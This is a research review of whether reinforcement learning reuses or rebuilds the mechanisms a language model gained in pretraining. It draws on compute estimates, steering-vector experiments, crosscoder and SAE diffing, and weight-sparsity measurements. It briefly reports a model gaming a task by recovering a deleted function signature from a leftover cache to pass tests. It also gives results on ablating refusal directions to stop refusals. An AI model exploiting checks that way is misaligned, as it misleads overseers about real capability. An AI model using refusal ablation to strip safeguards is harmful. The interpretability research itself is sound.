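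Anthropic's early reasoning models may be a larger example. Jared Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) reports the company's pretraining losses, which measure how well its models predict text before any RL. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first of them to reason at length, and Ord estimates that RL for that generation of models used roughly 1% of pretraining compute.

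Ord also split the improvement from 3.6 to 3.7 into two parts. The newer model did somewhat better with the length of reasoning held fixed, but most of the gain came from its ability to make good use of about 30 times as many tokens. A network that writes 30 times as much can get further by running the same computation more often. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also reports that more RL doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single pass through the network. Both observations suggest that RL reuses pretrained mechanisms rather than rebuilding them, although the evidence comes from scores, not the models' internals.

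The best objection to the information argument is that reward bits don't limit how far the weights can move. If a faulty checker rewards rollouts at random, its rewards contain no information about any task, but they still produce advantages, and each update still changes the weights. The reward bit determines whether a rollout's 10,000 tokens become more or less likely, and the tokens determine the direction of the weight change.

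A network can also acquire a new computation without new information from outside. Suppose a model can work out 17 × 24 only by writing out the steps. If it trains on its own final answers to thousands of such problems, without the steps, it may learn to output 408 directly. Its weights would then perform a calculation it previously had to write out, even though it was given no answer it couldn't already work out. The sharpening methods in Huang and colleagues' work on self-improvement also use no outside information. Compute can therefore build mechanisms that we would miss by counting only the bits of information in the reward. This is the strongest reason not to treat low information as proof that pretrained mechanisms persist.

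Another common objection is that much RL compute goes into generating rollouts, which doesn't update the weights. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, disputes the size of this effect in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Generation takes one forward pass per token, while training takes the equivalent of three, so generation should use about a quarter of the operations if the software is efficient. Cassano attributes the impression that it uses far more to poorly optimised open-source software. Excluding generation would then reduce the ratio by a quarter, which is trivial compared with a factor of 40,000. The correction matters more when developers measure compute in GPU-hours, because generation often leaves chips partly idle.

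### Denser feedback in the Composer models

The estimate of one bit per rollout assumes a pass/fail reward, and heavy RL doesn't always use one. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards for correctness, concise code and good engineering practice, with extra terms for communication and a penalty for long or slow work. The penalty rises quickly at first and then more slowly, so extra effort adds more to the penalty on an easy task than on a hard one.

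For the next version, Cursor also added feedback inside the rollout. *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and then makes hundreds of valid calls. The final reward hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's token probabilities with the hint in place. It then trains the model, without the hint, to match those probabilities more closely on that turn. Each token in the turn gets its own target instead of a share in a single reward.

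This weakens the argument from scarce information, but it doesn't strongly support the rebuilding view. The same network provides the targets when given a hint, so they can show only what it can already do with that hint. The method trains it to do the same without the hint. RL may have to add a connection that triggers the behaviour, but the mechanism for choosing a valid tool is already there.

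Cursor also keeps rewards informative by changing the tasks. During RL, the model came to solve most of its training problems, and by the formula above, predictable results carry little information. Cursor therefore selected and created harder tasks as the run went on, and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type, an agent removes a feature from a working codebase and the model has to rebuild it until the tests pass. The model sometimes found workarounds, in one case recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover type-checking cache. Rewarding a workaround strengthens it, so a count of bits doesn't measure what the model learned.

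Composer 2 also provides some evidence about whether large-scale RL narrows a model's range of solutions. Over the run, both its average score and its best score among several attempts rose on held-out tasks. Cursor concludes that RL extended the model's coverage and did not merely reweight a fixed set of solutions. However, the result does not rule out mere reweighting, which can also raise the best score. For example, if reweighting raises a success rate from 1% to 50%, 16 attempts will almost always include a success, whereas before they seldom did. The result does show that heavy RL need not cause the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found.

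In a further experiment, Cursor trained copies of a smaller Qwen model on three different amounts of code, then gave each the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same RL. Copies that predicted code better also earned more reward after the same number of RL steps. Equal RL compute thus produced unequal improvement, and the difference came from the earlier training on text, as expected under the selection view.

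### Diminishing returns to RL compute

Ord uses OpenAI's published graphs to estimate how much RL compute improves performance. o1's score on AIME rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much compute for answering questions, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much RL compute. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. The curve for o1 and o3 together is similar, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord estimates that a gain comparable to one generation of GPT models would take a millionfold increase.

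Early RL was good value despite these returns because it added little to the total cost of training. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times as much RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. When RL costs as much as pretraining, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. Ord concludes that developers can't get much further by scaling up RL.

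Epoch AI replies that the data are limited. The graphs contain few points, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was cheap, and a better algorithm more than doubled the slope in one academic comparison. The figure of 10,000 therefore roughly describes OpenAI's early recipe and may not apply to models trained in 2026.

If scores rise with the logarithm of RL compute, then whatever the slope, going from 10% to 100% of pretraining compute adds about as much as going from 1% to 10%. Performance should therefore not change abruptly when the two budgets become equal, which makes equal compute an unlikely threshold for RL to begin rebuilding a model. The network could still change abruptly inside while its scores rise smoothly.

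### What to extrapolate from

The number of operations is the easiest quantity to find and the least useful for predicting whether pretrained mechanisms will persist. The ratio of RL operations to pretraining operations depends on the base model as well as the RL. For an RL run of 10²⁴ operations, the ratio is 1 with a base that took 10²⁴ operations to pretrain and 0.1 with a same-sized base that took 10²⁵, even though the amount of RL is the same.

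The number of updates reflects change in a network more directly than compute does, but the effect of each update depends on the learning rate, the batch size and how many rollouts have a nonzero advantage. Reward bits are a better guide to how much a model could have learned about its tasks, and developers could calculate them from success rates. They leave out feedback such as Cursor's hints, as well as anything a network learns from its own computation.

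Distance moved from the base model is the best of the four because it measures an effect of training rather than the effort put into it. Ten thousand equal steps in random directions move the weights about 100 step lengths from where they started, while the same number in one direction moves them 10,000, even though both runs could use the same compute. Researchers can measure distance in the weights or, with KL divergence, in the outputs, and the two measures may disagree.

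A model's distance from its base doesn't identify a mechanism either, but researchers can plot the results of direct tests against it. For example, they can test whether an ablation has the same effect at successive checkpoints of one long run as it does in the base model. If the effects fade steadily with distance, researchers can estimate how well they would hold in a more heavily trained model by measuring how far that model has moved. When a developer doesn't release the weights, the number of rollouts with a nonzero advantage is a better substitute for distance than the compute ratio.

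## Whether base models already contain the reasoning behaviours of thinking models

Base models already contain many of the internal directions used by thinking models, which are trained to reason at length in writing before they answer. In the best-known experiment, researchers added such directions to a base model's activations at moments chosen by a thinking model. This closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between the two models when the thinking model came from light reinforcement learning (RL), and about a tenth when it came from distillation. The RL result is the strongest evidence from model internals that thinking models reuse pretrained mechanisms, but it depends on the thinking model choosing when to add the directions, and larger models closed only about half the gap on harder problems.

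### Small pushes on a base model

A very small change can produce some of the improvement from RL. According to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a base model can do almost as well as its RL-trained version when given the first two tokens of its answer. The effect comes from associations in the training data, and changing those associations can remove it.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used RL to train a single steering vector at a single layer while the model's own weights stayed frozen. Earlier work had shown that one such vector per layer can match a fully trained model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. Its main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Starting the base model's answers with "To"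 raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the favoured word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

Vectors at other layers also raised accuracy, but in a different way. The shifts they produced at the end of the network had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with one another, but only about 0.21 with the shift from the last-layer vector. So a vector that reproduces the gain from RL shows that the base model can reach that performance with a small intervention, but ordinary RL changes all the weights and may produce the gain differently.

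The vectors also carried over between related models, though unevenly. In three model families, vectors trained on a base model and inserted into its instruction-tuned version gave 55% to 94% of the gain from that version's own vectors. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned version to the base model gave only 28% to 38%. In versions specialised in mathematics, vectors from the base model gave only about a third of the possible gain. A researcher can therefore expect a useful steering vector from a base model to have some effect in a lightly modified descendant, but can't assume how large the effect will be.

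### Steering at moments chosen by the thinking model

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) studied nine pairs of base and thinking models. Four of the thinking models belong to the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, which another group trained by RL directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Four others were trained by distillation, and one by both distillation and RL.

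They first used a very small sparse autoencoder (SAE) to sort the sentences in each thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. A category might cover checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then trained one steering vector per category to make the base model predict the thinking model's next token at places where the two models disagreed.

Finally, they let the base model write solutions with the thinking model running alongside. Where both models predicted the same next token, the base model wrote it. Where they disagreed, the thinking model's activations determined a category, and the researchers added that category's vector to the base model before it chose the token. These are the results for the four RL-trained pairs on MATH500, a set of competition problems:

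| Parameters | Base model | Base model with steering | Thinking model | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Averaged over this test and two others, the base models recovered about 76% of the gap, with steering vectors applied to roughly 5 to 12% of tokens. Replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the base model perform worse than it did without steering. Using the trained vectors but choosing the category at random recovered only 20 to 28% of the gap.

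Steering recovers less of the improvement in larger models than the average suggests. On MATH500, the unrecovered part grew from less than half a point in the smallest model to 14 points in the largest. The other set of competition problems shows the same pattern, with steering recovering about half the gap at 7 and 32 billion parameters. But on easy school problems, it recovered 94% of the gap in the largest model.

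Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms its base already has. *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, which reports interventions on the base of one RL-trained model on hard competition problems, similarly attributes the gain from RL to a few decisions that the base model would not make. But knowing when to check a result, and which result to check, can be most of the difficulty, and in Venhoff and colleagues' steering experiment a fully trained thinking model makes these decisions after reading the problem and everything written so far.

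They argue that a handful of vectors, applied occasionally, can't carry enough information to produce correct answers. But the schedule, meaning which tokens receive a vector and which vector each receives, can carry a lot. If 6% of the tokens in a 1,000-token solution each receive one of 15 vectors, the choice of positions can carry up to 327 bits and the choice of vectors another 234, while an AIME answer needs only 10. There is no sign that thinking models pass on answers this way. Still, the schedule contains results of the thinking model's computation, and the experiment doesn't show whether RL created that computation or the base model already had it.

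The same procedure recovered about 10% of the gap for the four distilled models, and essentially none for the two smallest. Venhoff and colleagues infer that distillation teaches mechanisms the base model lacks, though they acknowledge that their vectors may instead work less well for these models. The procedure recovered about 20% of the gap for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained first on reasoning examples and then with RL.

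The QwQ result matters for heavy RL because developers often fine-tune on reasoning examples before RL, as DeepSeek did with R1. If this fine-tuning creates new mechanisms, later RL may reuse those instead of mechanisms from pretraining. A researcher could then find that RL changed very little and still learn nothing useful from studying the base model.

### Why a distilled model writes "Wait"

Ward and colleagues found a direction that induces backtracking in the distilled model but not in the base model. This direction is only one part of the mechanism. It does not directly raise the probability of "Wait", so later layers have to convert it into that word. It is also active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the distilled model sometimes backtracks without it. A direction taken from the distilled model did not make the base model backtrack either.

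In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) looked for what distillation had added to a different model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose base is Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each transformer layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. The researchers put the base model's MLPs back into the distilled model and trained a sparse set of extra features, called an adapter, alongside each MLP to approximate the difference between the base and distilled versions. Each of the 229,000 extra features therefore represents some change in MLP computation.

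In one example, the distilled model correctly worked out that the sum of two number bases was 70 and then wrote "Wait". The extra features that promoted this word depended on other extra features that respond to the prompt's formatting, and otherwise on the base model's representations. The researchers found no extra feature that checked the answer or represented doubt, and the "70" itself contributed almost nothing. Distillation seems to have made the model more likely to write "Wait" without giving it a new way to notice mistakes, though the base model's MLPs might still do some checking.

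Two groups of extra features, 5,623 in all or about 2.5% of the total, control hesitation. Removing them from the adapter cut the frequency of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved response length. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the 2025 AIME. Suppressing the same features in the distilled model also shortened its responses, but accuracy fell slightly more. This is better evidence than steering a base model, because it shows that the trained model relies on these features.

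Most of the other changes had little to do with the style of reasoning. When a language model sorted the extra features by the text that activates them, about 48% looked like ordinary language features, 37% concerned mathematics, science or code, and only 9% concerned behaviour typical of thinking models. Removing the language features lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, nearly as much as removing the reasoning features (2.9 points), and removing the technical features lowered it by 1.7. If training taught the model only when to reason, we would not expect so many other changes.

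Many of these changes could still be minor, because the method counts even a slight rotation of an MLP's old output as a change. Hu and colleagues also kept the distilled model's attention heads throughout, so their analysis does not explain any new computation in those heads.

### Formatting changes first

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, over 600 steps of RL with GRPO. They trained one SAE on activations from all 13 checkpoints so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and paragraph breaks, while those that weakened responded more to the content of the problem.

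Their checker rewarded an answer only if it was correct and in a required format. The strict score below uses the same rule. For the second row, the researchers added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model.

| Model | Strict score | Correct in any format | Required format used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
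| After 600 steps of RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched RL on all three measures within the margin of error, though the paper's abstract gives a lower figure, about 80% of the gain. Most of that gain came from formatting answers correctly. The starting model already found the right answer in more than a quarter of cases but usually failed to mark it the way the checker required.

Gains from better formatting are limited, because the strict score can't exceed the share of correct answers. Du, Tang and colleagues continued training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate, after which the model used the required format 98% of the time. The longer training also helped the model solve more problems. Its accuracy regardless of format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in the same test.

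These changes came in the order the rebuilding view predicts, with easy reuse of existing mechanisms first and other improvements later. About 86% of the strengthening of features happened in the first 50 steps. But slow gains in accuracy are also consistent with the selection view, and nobody has traced the later gains to new mechanisms.

The study also identified a small set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing them from the RL-trained model lowered its accuracy on school word problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than a point. Yet holding the arithmetic features at a raised level in the starting model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's solutions but faded during the starting model's. The weak version of persistence holds, since the directions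 exist in both models. RL changed whatever keeps them active, and a fixed vector can't reproduce that change.

Showing the model a few worked examples before RL improved its accuracy on easy problems almost as much as RL did. Its accuracy on school word problems rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, compared with 76.0% for the RL-trained model without examples. On MATH-500, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. As with steering in the larger Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, the examples produced a much smaller share of RL's improvement on the harder problems.

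### Features and circuits under RL and fine-tuning

It is hard to say whether ten changed features are few or many without something to compare them with. For *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, researchers applied both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL to the same base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same mathematics data. They then used crosscoders to measure how specific each feature was to the trained model:

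specificity = ‖d_trained‖ / (‖d_trained‖ + ‖d_base‖)

Here d is the vector the crosscoder uses to write the feature into each model's activations. A value of 0.5 means both models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the trained model has it. Most features were close to 0.5 under both methods. SFT also produced many features above 0.8, some close to 1, while RL produced very few. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

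The few features that did distinguish the RL model kept changing. The 50 most specific features at one checkpoint hardly overlapped with the 50 at the next until near the end of training, whereas under SFT many of the top 50 persisted from early on. RL might have been exploring representations that longer training would consolidate. But the turnover could also be noise, since small fluctuations can reorder the top 50 when almost no features are specific to RL. The researchers also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, which makes features harder to match across checkpoints.

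They then looked for the features behind RL's improvement on subjects outside mathematics. They selected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not, and found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active in the RL model across five benchmarks. Zeroing these features in the RL models lowered scores on those questions by 14 to 46 points, and amplifying them in the base models raised scores by 12 to 56 points.

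The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. On the chosen questions, the base model starts at 0% and the RL model at 100%, so almost any disturbance brings their scores closer together. Random guessing among four options would give the base model 25 points. Some gains are well above that, such as the 56 points on a science quiz, but several are below it.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also casts doubt on how much RL strengthens reasoning features. In its SAE analysis, RL strengthened features tied to the prompt rather than the discourse-level features that other researchers had associated with reasoning.

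Circuit comparisons support the view that mechanisms persist under RL, but less strongly than the headline figures suggest. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) searched for the attention heads that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needs to answer science questions. They repeated the search after SFT, and again after training the SFT model further with RL. In the best-scoring runs, the RL model's circuit kept 72.5% of the heads in the original circuit, and the SFT model's kept 59.0%.

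The original circuit, however, contains 297 heads, more than half of all the heads in the model. A random set of heads as large as the RL model's circuit would include about 51% of them, and one as large as the fine-tuned model's would include about 46%. The overlap is therefore 21 percentage points above chance for RL and 13 for SFT. RL began from the fine-tuned model, so it appears to have restored heads that SFT had dropped, but the difference may also arise because the search returns somewhat different heads each time.

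Rojas Nunez and colleagues also found that the RL model's outputs had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence, even though its circuit had changed less. Using KL divergence to predict how well circuits survive would therefore have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, found more change under RL. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between a model's blocks matters, in four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. In the three pairs where the model learned from its own fresh rollouts, signals mostly became stronger and importance spread over more connections. On one set of problems at one setting, average signal strength rose by 19% in a DeepSeek model and 14% in a Mistral model.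 On a second set, though, the DeepSeek model's signals weakened slightly at three of four settings. The fourth pair learned from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and showed no consistent change.

Components already present in the base model may simply be doing more of the computation in these models. But the more components the computation is spread across, the less of it a small circuit found in the base model will explain after reinforcement learning, which is a problem for the causal version of persistence.

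### Truthfulness carries over and refusal does not

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether directions from a base model work in models derived from it. They compared base models with their fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions across several model families, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. None of these models had been trained for reasoning by RL.

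A truthfulness direction can be found by subtracting a model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones. In the Llama models, a classifier built on the base model's direction sorted true from false statements in the post-trained model about as well as one built on the post-trained model's own direction, differing by less than four points on all six test sets. Adding the base model's direction also flipped the post-trained model's judgements about as effectively as adding its own.

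They found a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. These are the results of removing or adding different versions of it in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Source of the refusal direction | Harmful requests refused after removal | Harmless requests refused after addition |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 36% | 98% |
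| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself | 1% | 100% |

A researcher who relied on the base model's direction would have concluded, wrongly, that no single direction controls refusal in the final model. The fine-tuned model shows how misleading steering can be. Adding the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction left its refusal of harmful ones at 99%. The direction could trigger refusal, yet the model didn't depend on it. (Removing the fine-tuned model's own direction lowered refusals only to 79%, so removal was a fairly weak intervention in this model.)

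The positions and layers that store facts were almost identical before and after post-training, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Copying activations from the base model into a post-trained one nearly always transferred the facts, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones that the base model could not use. This supports the causal version of persistence for factual knowledge but counts against the strong version.

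One plausible reason for the difference is that predicting text already requires a model to track what is true, while post-training is designed to change when a model refuses. If so, transfer should be worst for the behaviours that post-training targets. Heavy RL targets reasoning and tool use, so the directions that matter most for those behaviours may transfer more like refusal than like truthfulness.

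### What the tools tend to miss

A crosscoder's training objective favours features that both models share. Suppose its dictionary has room for one more feature. A concept that both models represent would reduce the reconstruction error by 1 in each model, or 2 in total. A concept that only the RL model represents would reduce it by 1.5. The crosscoder will learn the shared concept, even though the RL-only concept is more informative about what RL did.

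In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) measured this bias on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. Every type of crosscoder they tried learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the dictionary for each model helped recover more of the exclusive concepts, but usually also produced more false positives.

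They found a similar difference in real models when they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. With an ordinary crosscoder, they found one broad feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions. With the modified version, they found several narrower ones, as well as a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama.

This bias can't fully explain the contrast between SFT and RL, because the same kind of crosscoder found many new features after SFT. But it does make a small count of RL-specific features a lower bound. RL could have added features that the crosscoder didn't learn because they were rarer or weaker than those from SFT.

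The single SAE that Du, Tang and colleagues used could also miss new features for other reasons. If the 13 checkpoints contributed equally to its training data, a feature that appeared only at the last one would be present in one thirteenth of that data. They also trained the SAE on activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began writing its solution. It left about half of the variation in those activations unexplained, which is a lot when searching for features that might be new.

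The studies also share authors. Ward worked on both studies of hesitation, and Venhoff and Neel Nanda worked on both the backtracking study and the steering experiment with nine pairs. The studies' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent papers would be.

The largest gap is in the amount of RL. In the experiments by Sinii and colleagues, each training step used 128 problems with 16 answers each, and answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were limited to about 4,000 tokens. A thousand such steps would produce at most 8.4 billion tokens. If they trained the whole network, these steps would take about 0.06% of the compute needed to pretrain a model of the same size on 18 trillion tokens, the upper figure for Qwen2.5. An RL run as large as pretraining would use about 1,600 times as much compute as these thousand steps.

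## Whether weight changes stay small as training lengthens

Longer reinforcement learning (RL) runs change more of a model's weights, even though each step stays small. Early studies reported that RL leaves most weights unchanged, which seemed to suggest that pretrained mechanisms persist, but much of that effect came from rounding. Nobody has shown a limit on how far the weights can move over a very long run. The number of changed weights is also not a reliable measure of whether a mechanism has changed.

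### The first measurements

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares public models from before and after RL. It measures update sparsity, the fraction of weights whose stored value stays the same. Sparsity was typically 70 to 95% after RL, but only 6 to 15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Several of the RL models learned from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. In the four that learned from their own rollouts, sparsity ranged from 68.5% to 86%, with the highest value in R1-Zero, by far the longest run.

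The changes were spread over all layers except the normalisation layers, which hardly changed. The change to a weight matrix was also nearly full rank, at more than 99% of the maximum, so it affected almost every independent direction. A full-rank change doesn't require changing many weights. In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, for example, changing only the diagonal alters 0.02% of the weights, and that change has full rank.

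The weight change can be full rank even if one component accounts for nearly all the improvement, as Cai and colleagues found. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that a long tail of weaker components follows the main one and makes up much of the change. These weaker components add to the rank even if they contribute little to performance.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs while freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. In one, the restricted model scored 72.2% on a set of competition problems, compared with 69.8% for the original model. The final weights of the two models agreed to within 0.0001, but this is a weak test because each training step moves a weight by only a few millionths. The result suggested that RL works on a small, specific part of the network.

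### What rounding hides

Most developers run language models in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to bf16 usually erases a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. The training software usually keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, where smaller changes accumulate, but the model computes with the rounded copy. If each training step moves the 0.02 weight by 0.000003, its rounded value changes after about 26 steps in the same direction.

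In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% are unchanged after rounding. This held throughout 400 steps of GRPO on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In *AuroraRL*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that 1 to 3% of weights changed per step in models with up to 72 billion parameters, and that the share stayed below 1% for most of an 800-step run.

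If each step changed 1% of the weights, chosen at random each time, 63% would have changed after 100 steps and 98% after 400. The observed totals are much lower, so many of the same weights must change repeatedly. Small weights are the most likely to do so. A weight of 0.0005 has a threshold of 0.000002, so a single step of 0.000003 can change it.

If rounding produces the sparsity, more precise numbers should remove it. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in a 32-bit format and got models that performed identically but had no update sparsity. So a model can gain from RL without sparse updates. Sparsity may even slow learning. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) finds that at a typical low learning rate, training in bf16 takes more steps to reach the same reward than training in FP16, a 16-bit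 format with finer rounding. Rounding weights up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely, closes the gap.

The reported share of changed weights also depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.00001, so they would count a weight that doubled from 0.000001 to 0.000002 as unchanged. With that tolerance, 22.6% of the weights in the RL-trained model DeepScaleR changed. When the stored values are compared exactly, the share is 46.2%. The early estimate that RL changes 5 to 30% of weights is therefore probably too low for many models.

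The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, matters even more. The usual choice, AdamW, divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so even a weight with tiny gradients takes a step of ordinary size. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes each step proportional to the gradient, so most of these tiny changes are lost to rounding. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Adam?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each optimiser. AdamW left 91.3% of weights unchanged and SGD left 99.99%, yet average scores in mathematics and science were almost equal, at 55.6 and 55.8. The number of changed weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

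### Three gates

Rounding explains why small changes disappear, but not why the surviving ones tend to fall in the same places across runs. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five RL runs that started from the same model. For each pair of runs, it divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in either. In the layer reported, this overlap was 0.55 to 0.60 across matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The paper calls the pattern highly consistent, but the overlap is only moderately above chance.

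They explain it with three "gates". The first is a limit on how far each step can change the model's outputs. RL adjusts the probabilities of responses the model has just sampled, and clipping restricts each adjustment even without a KL penalty. If a step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, they show that the length of the weight change is at most about

√(2K/μ)

where μ measures how strongly the outputs respond in the least sensitive direction the step uses. If μ is 4 and K is 0.0002, the step can be no longer than 0.01. If μ is close to zero, the weights can move a long way while the outputs hardly change, and the limit means little.

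The second gate is the geometry that pretraining gave the network. A weight matrix can be split into pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value. Changes to the strongest pairs tend to affect the outputs most, so Zhu and colleagues argue that a training step with a limited effect on the outputs will mostly change weaker pairs. RL hardly changed the strengths and rotated the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both more. The same was true of models trained as agents. The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest weight changes and makes the changes look sparser than they are.

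A matrix can keep its singular values and still compute something different. For example, a matrix that triples the first of two inputs and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1, and so does one that triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. *ISO* (2026) reports that RL keeps the singular values close to the base model's and produces new behaviour by changing the singular vectors. Stable singular values are therefore consistent with the selection view but only weak evidence for it.

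To test whether geometry determines where changes fall, Zhu and colleagues altered a base model without changing what it computes. An attention head passes information through one matrix (the value matrix) and then another (the output matrix). They rotated the coordinates between the two and built the reverse rotation into the second matrix. If R is the rotation, its effect cancels because

R Rᵀ = I

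They did this in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in one of them also shuffled the order of the heads. They then ran RL on the altered model and on two unaltered copies. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones.

The experiment shows that which weights RL changes depends on how pretraining happened to arrange them. It doesn't show that RL avoids strong directions, because the rotation preserves each matrix's singular values. It also shows that a map of changed weights reveals little about mechanisms, since RL changed different weights in the original and rotated models even though both perform the same computation.

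### Longer runs from one starting model

Zhu and colleagues also counted unchanged weights in five public models that other groups had trained by RL from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two came from NVIDIA's ProRL project, which trained for much longer and, according to its developers, expanded the range of problems the model could solve.

| Trained model | Training tasks | Algorithm | Weights unchanged by RL |
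|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | mathematics | GRPO | 53.8% |
| Archer-Code | code | GRPO | 52.5% |
| DeepCoder | code | GRPO | 45.5% |
| ProRL | mixed | GRPO | 38.4% |
| ProRL, version 2 | mixed | REINFORCE++ | 36.3% |

The prolonged training lasted more than 3,000 steps and changed over 60% of the weights, compared with 46% for DeepScaleR. We can't attribute the whole difference to length, because NVIDIA also trained on more varied tasks, including science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and used a different algorithm for the second version.

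The starting model had been distilled from R1, and that SFT stage had left only 2.8% of the weights at their pretrained values. The percentages in the table therefore measure only the effect of RL after SFT, not how much of the pretrained network survived both stages.

Checkpoints from a single run are better evidence about the effect of training length, because the data and algorithm stay the same. Zhu and colleagues found that the density of changed weights in one run grew from step 240 to step 720 and again by step 1,200, while the places with the most changes stayed the same. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of merging separately trained models, tracked models with 1 and 4 billion parameters during PPO training. The share of unchanged weights fell in both as training continued, although accuracy fluctuated. In *Do We Need Adam?*, the share of unchanged weights also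 fell under AdamW but barely moved under SGD. After a 500-step run on tasks that grew harder as the model improved, AdamW had left 86.7% of weights unchanged and SGD 99.8%.

In the run that Mukherjee and colleagues tracked in 2025, the share of unchanged weights seemed to level off at around 80%. They suggest that training length affects this share mainly early on, because R1-Zero trained for more than 20 times as many steps and still had 86% of its weights unchanged. But R1-Zero is also about a hundred times larger, and they found that larger models in the same family tended to keep a larger share of their weights unchanged. They acknowledge that all their models, including R1-Zero, might be severely undertrained, though they think this is unlikely.

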